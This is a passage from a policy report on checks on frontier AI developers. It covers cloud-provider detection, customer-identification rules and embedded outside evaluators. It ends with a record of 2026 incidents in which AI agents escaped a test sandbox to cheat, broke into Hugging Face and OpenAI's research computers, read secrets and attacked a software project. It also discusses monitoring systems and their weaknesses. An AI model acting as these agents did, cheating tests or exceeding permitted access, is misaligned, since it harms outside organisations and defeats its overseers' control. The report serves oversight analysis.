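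It is unclear whether the joint board still meets. Microsoft's more recent publications describe reviews that the company runs itself. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has its own procedure for deciding whether to deploy a model. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that in the year to June 2026 Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release and carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses.

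These reviews could catch a fault that OpenAI had missed, and Microsoft can refuse to put a model in its own products, though the totals do not show how often it has refused. Internal reviews also give OpenAI's staff no formal way to object when Microsoft is the one rushing, and they needed one in 2022.

### When providers have cut customers off

Microsoft's action in September 2025 against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, shows how little a provider may know about a customer. In August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, had reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, after employee protests, and said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

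Microsoft opened another review after the August report, examining its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, but not the customer's files. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the evidence supported parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

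Microsoft had no ownership stake in the government unit, but it did business with Israel's defence ministry and kept its other contracts with the ministry. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to store them with Amazon. A provider that acts alone may therefore inconvenience a customer without stopping the customer's activity.

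Three other well-known cases differ in who noticed the problem:

| Case | What had happened | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Users of the social network Parler posted calls for violence around the attack on the US Capitol | The posts were public; Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples over several weeks |
| Amazon and NSO Group, 2021 | NSO's customers used its spyware against journalists and activists, partly through Amazon's servers | Amnesty International |
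| Microsoft and users of stolen credentials, 2024 | A group used stolen customer credentials to get around safeguards on OpenAI's models and make harmful images | Microsoft |

Amazon stopped hosting Parler and closed accounts linked to NSO. Microsoft blocked one group's access and sued its members. Neither provider is known to have owned shares in the organisations it acted against, so these cases do not show how a provider would treat a company it partly owned.

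Providers seem to find problems themselves when the evidence is public or when they are among the victims, as Microsoft was when someone stole its customers' credentials. They are less likely to find harm to other people when the evidence is in a customer's private data. A developer that concealed a dangerous test result would be hard to detect for the same reason Unit 8200 was.

As with financial collapses, a few famous cases cannot show how often providers detect problems, because a company that quietly closes a fraudster's account gets no press coverage. Providers may also have raised concerns with AI developers in private. But there is no similarly prominent case of a cloud provider suspending a frontier developer because its model was dangerous.

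### Platforms that resell models

A cloud company can see more of what its customers do when it sells access to a finished model than when it rents out bare machines. When it sells model access, the customer's requests and the model's answers pass through the company's own service, where software can scan them for signs of misuse.

The large platforms have monitored for abuse in different ways. In 2025 Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI Service described automatic filters and a separate system that looked for repeated abuse. Microsoft could keep suspicious exchanges for up to 30 days and authorised staff could review them, though some customers could get permission to opt out. Amazon's documentation for its Bedrock platform described automated detection, with no employee reading customers' requests.

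Reselling can also reduce what the developer sees. Microsoft promised its customers that OpenAI would not receive their requests. Microsoft would therefore have the evidence of any misuse through Azure, while OpenAI would know more about how the model worked. A criminal could also use the same model through several platforms and do too little on each to attract attention. These gaps matter more as resale grows, and cloud platforms already bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

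Platforms have a financial conflict here too, because they earn money from each request. But losing one abusive customer costs a large platform little, and keeping that customer could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. The incentive is different when the model itself is at fault, because withdrawing it would affect every customer who uses it. Scanning for misuse is therefore weak evidence about whether a platform would act against a developer.

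### Rules on identifying customers

The US government has tried since 2021 to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. An executive order that January told the Commerce Department to propose rules, and another in 2023 told it to add reporting on foreign customers who train powerful AI models. The department's proposal, published on 29 January 2024, would require cloud companies to verify who opened and used each foreign account (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the requirement would also cover the companies' foreign resellers, and the government could restrict access for people involved in cyberattacks.

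The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in a version based on the text from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, from a company that sells identity checks, still described the rule as not final in 2026. A draft House bill from January of that year, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would order the Commerce Department to require such checks, and there would be less need for that if providers already had to carry them out.

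President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, and Trump has extended that emergency until April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The department could therefore still finish at least part of the rule.

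In November 2026 the government instead used export controls on chips. It had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre abroad could therefore rent a Chinese company access to chips that needed a licence to be shipped to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an end to this.

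Since 19 November, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is fairly low, since a frontier developer may use tens of thousands of accelerators.

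Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule limits some obvious workarounds. The rule combines the capacity of data centres that are linked and work as a single system. An operator may also need a licence if it starts serving a restricted customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

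The rule gives chip suppliers a legal reason to ask what happens to their products after delivery, and data centres a reason to find out who owns their customers. But it makes them check nationality rather than safety, so a Chinese company might break the rule by training a harmless model, and an American company could train a dangerous one without raising any question under it. The 2024 proposal has the same limitation because it covers only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend record keeping to American developers, which would cover OpenAI and Anthropic.

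### How much of a check there was to lose

Critics of integration can point out that a separate cloud provider has power over a developer because it controls machines the developer cannot easily replace and has some evidence of how the developer uses them. Sceptics can reply that providers profit from that use and have rarely, if ever, interfered with a large AI customer.

The record so far supports the sceptics, though profit only partly explains it. Microsoft had no stake in Unit 8200 but missed what the unit was doing because it could not look at the data. With GPT-4, Microsoft had access to the model and a review board, but it also had a product to launch. Neither case shows what a well-informed supplier with nothing to gain would do. Frontier AI has few such suppliers, because the companies with the best access to models have usually invested in the developers.

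Integration may therefore weaken detection only slightly. It could even improve detection, since a company that owns both the cloud and the models can let its security staff inspect code and data that a contract would bar an outside provider from inspecting.

The loss of independent enforcement is more serious. Journalists and employees persuaded Microsoft to act against Unit 8200, which it could do without shutting down a business of its own. If Google's AI laboratory caused similar concern, they would have no separate cloud company to persuade. They would have to convince Google to act against itself, or convince a government to force it to.

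A separate provider would also be more useful to a government monitoring developers. It could report a hidden training run without incriminating itself, provided the law protected it from breach-of-contract claims by the developer and punished it for staying silent. With an integrated company, the government would have to send its own inspectors to get evidence of the same quality. No US rule yet requires cloud providers to make such reports on American developers, so integration is removing a potential checkpoint more than an existing one.

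## Who chooses, pays and edits outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can see how a model behaves, which cloud providers usually cannot, but evaluators depend on the developer for access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators will see more than earlier ones did, though the developers still control most of the terms.

### The September pledges

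In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the main passage.

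OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The pledge followed news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Both companies also promised evaluators some freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later.

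In a third, less specific promise, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A developer could keep that pledge without giving anyone outside the company the access an employee has.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, explains why access before release matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final snapshot of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a model with harmful goals could already have tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot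 learn by testing the model alone. Apollo argues that testing the final snapshot could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit if developers accepted this argument, because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. These are the main terms of five of the agreements:

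| Evaluator | Chosen by | Who pays | What it can see | Who can redact | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic; Accenture also invests | Access comparable to an employee's | Not clear | Not clear; both plan to invest over five years |
| METR | Anthropic | METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Anthropic, within set categories | Not clear; a critic says at Anthropic's discretion |
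| METR | OpenAI | As above | Snapshots and records from one large training run | Not clear | Not clear; the first phase covers one run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Not clear | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions | After four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce works unpaid; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions | After six weeks |

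Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, as an evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Who pays outside evaluators varies much more than who chooses them. Transluce accepts no payment, while Anthropic funds Accenture's work. But even an unpaid evaluator may want to work with the developer again, and the developer decides whether it can.

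### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The consultancy Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will look for ways to make models misbehave, assess whether the models follow their intended goals, and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

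Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture, in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The companies planned to develop products for banks, hospitals and governments, and to invest together in a centre for designing new products. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

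An unfavorable evaluation could therefore make Accenture's own products harder to sell. Accenture would have this conflict even if a government paid for the evaluations, because its consultants would still be selling Claude to clients. But those clients would blame Accenture if it approved a model that then damaged their businesses, so it has more reason to look for faults they would notice than for dangers to other people.

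Anthropic's criteria for independence cover only part of this conflict. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A company as large as Accenture could probably survive without Anthropic's business, so it might meet these criteria and still lose a great deal by publishing a damaging report. A stricter test would be based on how much business the evaluator could lose, because the prospect of a large loss might keep it quiet.

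Functional separation might reduce the conflict. For example, Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators apart from the staff who sell Claude and avoid tying the evaluators' pay to those sales. The EU requires similar separation for risk managers at investment funds. But Accenture's senior managers would still be responsible for both businesses.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks the money for outside evaluators should come from a shared pool or from governments, but is paying directly because neither source exists yet. That is a reasonable explanation of why Anthropic pays, but not of why the first evaluator had to be a major business partner.

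### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. This access is far closer to Amodei's pledge than a test of a finished model would be.

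Outside evaluators have found problems even with short periods of inside access. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. Both developers employ people to build and check these systems, so the outsiders found weaknesses that insiders had missed. The exercises do not show how many problems the insiders had already found and fixed, so they cannot be used to judge which group finds more.

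A small team will still miss a lot. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. The six at Anthropic have to assess a company with thousands of employees. METR may grow, because it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But money alone won't quickly produce more people who can examine a frontier model, and developers compete to hire them.

### OpenAI's four pilots

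OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations with different tasks.

Apollo Research has the broadest questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, safe and under control. The team has four claims to check:

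- Training did not encourage such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for bad behaviour, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only for this run and with the access the two sides have agreed. METR would also test OpenAI's monitoring again under a preliminary agreement.

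Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and run some of their own tests.

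Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, and OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but says this looks a lot like contract work. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public an independent check.

Apollo, METR and Transluce study overlapping subjects, so one team might notice something another had missed. But all three rely on models and records that OpenAI supplies, so they could all miss the same problem. Transluce plans to use some of its own tools, which would reduce the risk from flawed tests but not from missing records.

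### How far OpenAI's access falls short

Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he concludes that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access, even if they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord. Transluce likewise describes the access under its own agreement as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Limited access to staff is one of the biggest constraints on outside evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

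Even Apollo's access to employees is restricted. OpenAI approves some employees for contact in advance, and if anyone else contacts the evaluators, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This protects confidential information, but it could discourage employees who want to report a problem without a manager finding out. An embedded team that cannot receive such reports loses one of the main benefits of working on site.

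OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders will be able to judge whether the limits came from a lack of time or from OpenAI's unwillingness to share.

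### The dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared for their trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

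Developers have good reason to protect some of this information. Publishing a more efficient training method could help a competitor catch up, and details of a weakness could help criminals. But another person told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For instance, a rival would want to know how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, and so would anyone worried that the company was losing control of its models.

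The Reuters account relies on unnamed sources and describes negotiations, so any signed agreement may leave out some of these demands. The terms Anthropic announced two days later give METR more freedom than the report might have suggested. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove agreed categories of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

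OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce let it see reports before publication or request redactions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule keeps false rumors out of reports, but it also gives OpenAI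 some control over accurate testimony that no written evidence supports.

Transluce's agreement has a broader restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Apollo worries most about these models when it argues for testing before release. If Transluce found a serious fault in one, the public might not hear about it from Transluce.

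Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which OpenAI describes as independent. This prevents a product manager from hiding a finding from the directors. However, the terms Transluce published don't provide for a similar report to a regulator. The US custody rule requires such a report when an accountant finds a serious discrepancy.

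### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

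METR was allowed to disclose that material was missing from its report and whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than not being told that anything is missing.

The redactions still matter because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of it had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Conflicts of interest are especially worrying when evidence is this ambiguous, and other researchers cannot check METR's judgement without seeing the evidence.

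Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. On a narrow reading, Anthropic kept this promise, because METR's conclusions about risk were published. But the public cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is the wrong approach while the science is so young. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks evaluators have useful work to do, but that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". If more of the evidence were public, researchers could argue about what it meant and eventually agree on better tests.

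Anthropic answers that some information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so a trusted evaluator should see it and explain the conclusions. Both positions have merit, but for different kinds of evidence. A method for getting round a safeguard probably needs to stay secret. A rough figure for how much faster researchers work with AI seems more suitable for publication, even if competitors would like to know it.

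Developers controlled what evaluators could disclose before embedding began. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what confidential information METR could reveal. Later agreements such as Apollo's and Transluce's improve on this where they let evaluators explain publicly how redactions affected their work.

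### Whether METR can afford to disagree

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because the two are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

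Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. Of its recent funding, $10 million came through a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but acknowledges that this is impossible to prove.

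These ties are weaker evidence of a conflict than a direct payment would be. The donors would need to care about METR's reports and influence them through two other organisations. If the RAND money counts towards the $71 million in commitments, it is about a seventh of the total, so METR could probably continue without it. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because a person might hesitate to accuse a friend's employer of recklessness, whoever paid for the work.

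Gyges's objection to METR's lack of power seems stronger. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. METR has no such authority, and Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever access METR has. Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. In Tirole's terms, continued access can be the reward for a lenient report, even if nobody says so.

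METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and poorly designed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not do such research in key fields.

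METR also published two versions of its review, one covering Anthropic's report as METR first received it and the other covering the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that people read the original. Publishing both prevents a developer from erasing the evaluator's criticism by correcting its report just before publication. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from this review too, and the criticism still appeared.

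This record counts against the claim that METR only repeats what Anthropic wants to hear, but it is less useful as evidence of what would happen in a more serious dispute. In both reviews METR criticised the company's evidence or its threshold but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither review would have forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it would be much harder for METR to say so and for Anthropic to keep working with it.

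### What standards would change

Anthropic and OpenAI both point out that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards. Without them, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms with a company that can choose someone else. A developer could favour the organisation that asks for the least access or accepts the most redactions, much as companies that pay for bond ratings can look for a generous agency.

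The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in independent evaluations. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its pilot, which will make the pilot easier to compare with other evaluations that report in the same way. The standard is voluntary, so developers don't have to accept its conditions, but they would have fewer lenient evaluators to choose from if most evaluators refused to work below the minimum.

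*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes going further by giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information so that they can check developers' claims about safety and security. Its levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. A six-week visit to examine selected tests would belong near the lower end. The levels would help readers judge how much reassurance each outside report offers.

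Developers' own safety policies leave much of this open. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies on 65 criteria, including their use of internal and external audits. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores measure written commitments, and a developer might do more or less than its policy says. Embedded evaluators could help find out what developers do in practice.

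Standards for access would not settle how evaluators should test models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, as EconoTimes reports. Repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Evaluators also need to test the software around an AI agent, because better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because they connected it to different tools.

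These technical details also affect re-checking, the best-supported way to keep evaluators honest. If a test can run only on the developer's computers, a second team also needs the developer's permission to run it. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to let another organisation repeat a random sample of the tests.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A shared fund would remove the direct payment from Anthropic to Accenture, but the reform in Gujarat went further by also taking the choice of auditor away from the plants and adding re-checks.

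### When a developer funds or buys the tester

A developer can also gain influence over the companies that supply tests and data. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI developed to measure models' abilities. Epoch publicly disclosed OpenAI's involvement only in December 2024, after OpenAI had used the problems to advertise a new model. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from doing so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

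OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check for this. The arrangement gave outsiders a reason to doubt the scores OpenAI had reported for its own model while its sponsorship was undisclosed, though it did not show that OpenAI had cheated. The held-back problems were a useful protection because they did not depend on trusting OpenAI. The earlier secrecy was harder to defend, since naming the sponsor would not have revealed any answers.

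Buying a supplier gives a developer more lasting influence. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, rivals had to worry about Scale's rankings and about whether Meta might learn what training data they were asking Scale to prepare. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. Google could protect its information by leaving, but that didn't help readers of Scale's rankings check whether the rankings were fair.

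OpenAI's planned purchase of Promptfoo raises a similar question about security testing. Promptfoo had published its core software, so customers can see the workings of many of its tests. But its owner can decide which new tests to develop first, and a missing test is much harder to notice than a faulty one. A customer who wants an independent view of an OpenAI model could also use a competing product.

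A developer may also try to buy an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good, or create more value, on its own. OpenAI then chose it as one of the four embedded assessors. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence, but an evaluator whose client might buy it has another reason to keep that client happy.

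## Who caught recent AI failures

Between July and October 2026, several organisations disclosed failures in which AI agents had acted against real companies and people. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The agents were in training, under test or at work inside a developer. The public accounts are detailed enough to show who noticed each failure first and who could have stopped it:

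| Failure | Who noticed first | How long it took | Who could stop it | Who investigated | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble | About two and a half days to shut the agents out | Hugging Face could block them; OpenAI could switch them off | Both companies; METR and Redwood Research | Hugging Face |
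| OpenAI's agents took control of some of its research computers | OpenAI | Ten days from the first attempt to the alert | OpenAI | OpenAI and advisers it hired | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during AISI's test | Probably a student | Up to three days | The project's maintainer could refuse the code; AISI could stop the agent | AISI and Anthropic, separately | AISI |
| Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests by Anthropic and a partner | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic and its partner | Anthropic and its partner | Anthropic |
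| Claude took unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic | About two months for a false police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The main accounts of the failures disclosed in July and August do not credit any cloud provider or chip supplier with raising the alarm. This is consistent with how little those companies can see of their customers' work.

### Hugging Face and the warnings inside OpenAI

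Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production network over a weekend. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, using a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise. The company shut the attacker out, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible.

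The agents were OpenAI's. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, and they had gone looking for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in began on 11 July:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
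- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents taking ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI therefore had evidence more than six weeks before Hugging Face did and could have stopped the agents, but it didn't act in time. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. There is no sign that anyone wanted to hide it, but stopping a test delays research, which may have made a mild interpretation more attractive.

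OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. It calculates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with the benefit of hindsight, and the June alert had also reached people who could have acted. A new rule for severe alerts may matter more, because it leaves less room for the kind of judgement that let the test continue in June. Staff who receive such an alert should now pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

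According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, ending on 13 July. Hugging Face could protect itself, but it could not stop the agents from attacking anyone else and did not know whom to warn. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

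Three days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

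A company that owned both businesses could have compared their logs and found the connection sooner, but it might have told nobody outside the company. As it was, Hugging Face had already informed the public and law enforcement, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret even if it had wanted to.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. An outside investigator who relied on developers' models could face the same obstacle, even when investigating one of those developers.

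### The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own research computers, beginning on 9 July. The company's security monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control over part of the research network and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI reports that customers' data was not affected.

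OpenAI took longer to notice this attack than Hugging Face took to end the one on its systems, though attacks are harder to spot on a network where agents are supposed to practise them. The alert also led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which outsiders had not yet traced to the company.

Outsiders can check the account of the Hugging Face break-in more easily than that of the attack on OpenAI's computers, because Hugging Face kept its own logs. Both companies agree that agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the intrusion ended on 13 July. Hugging Face's longer report in late July is less independent, since OpenAI contributed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The public has only OpenAI's record of the attack on its own computers, though the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

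### What METR and Redwood found in August

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the paper's conclusions except where noted.

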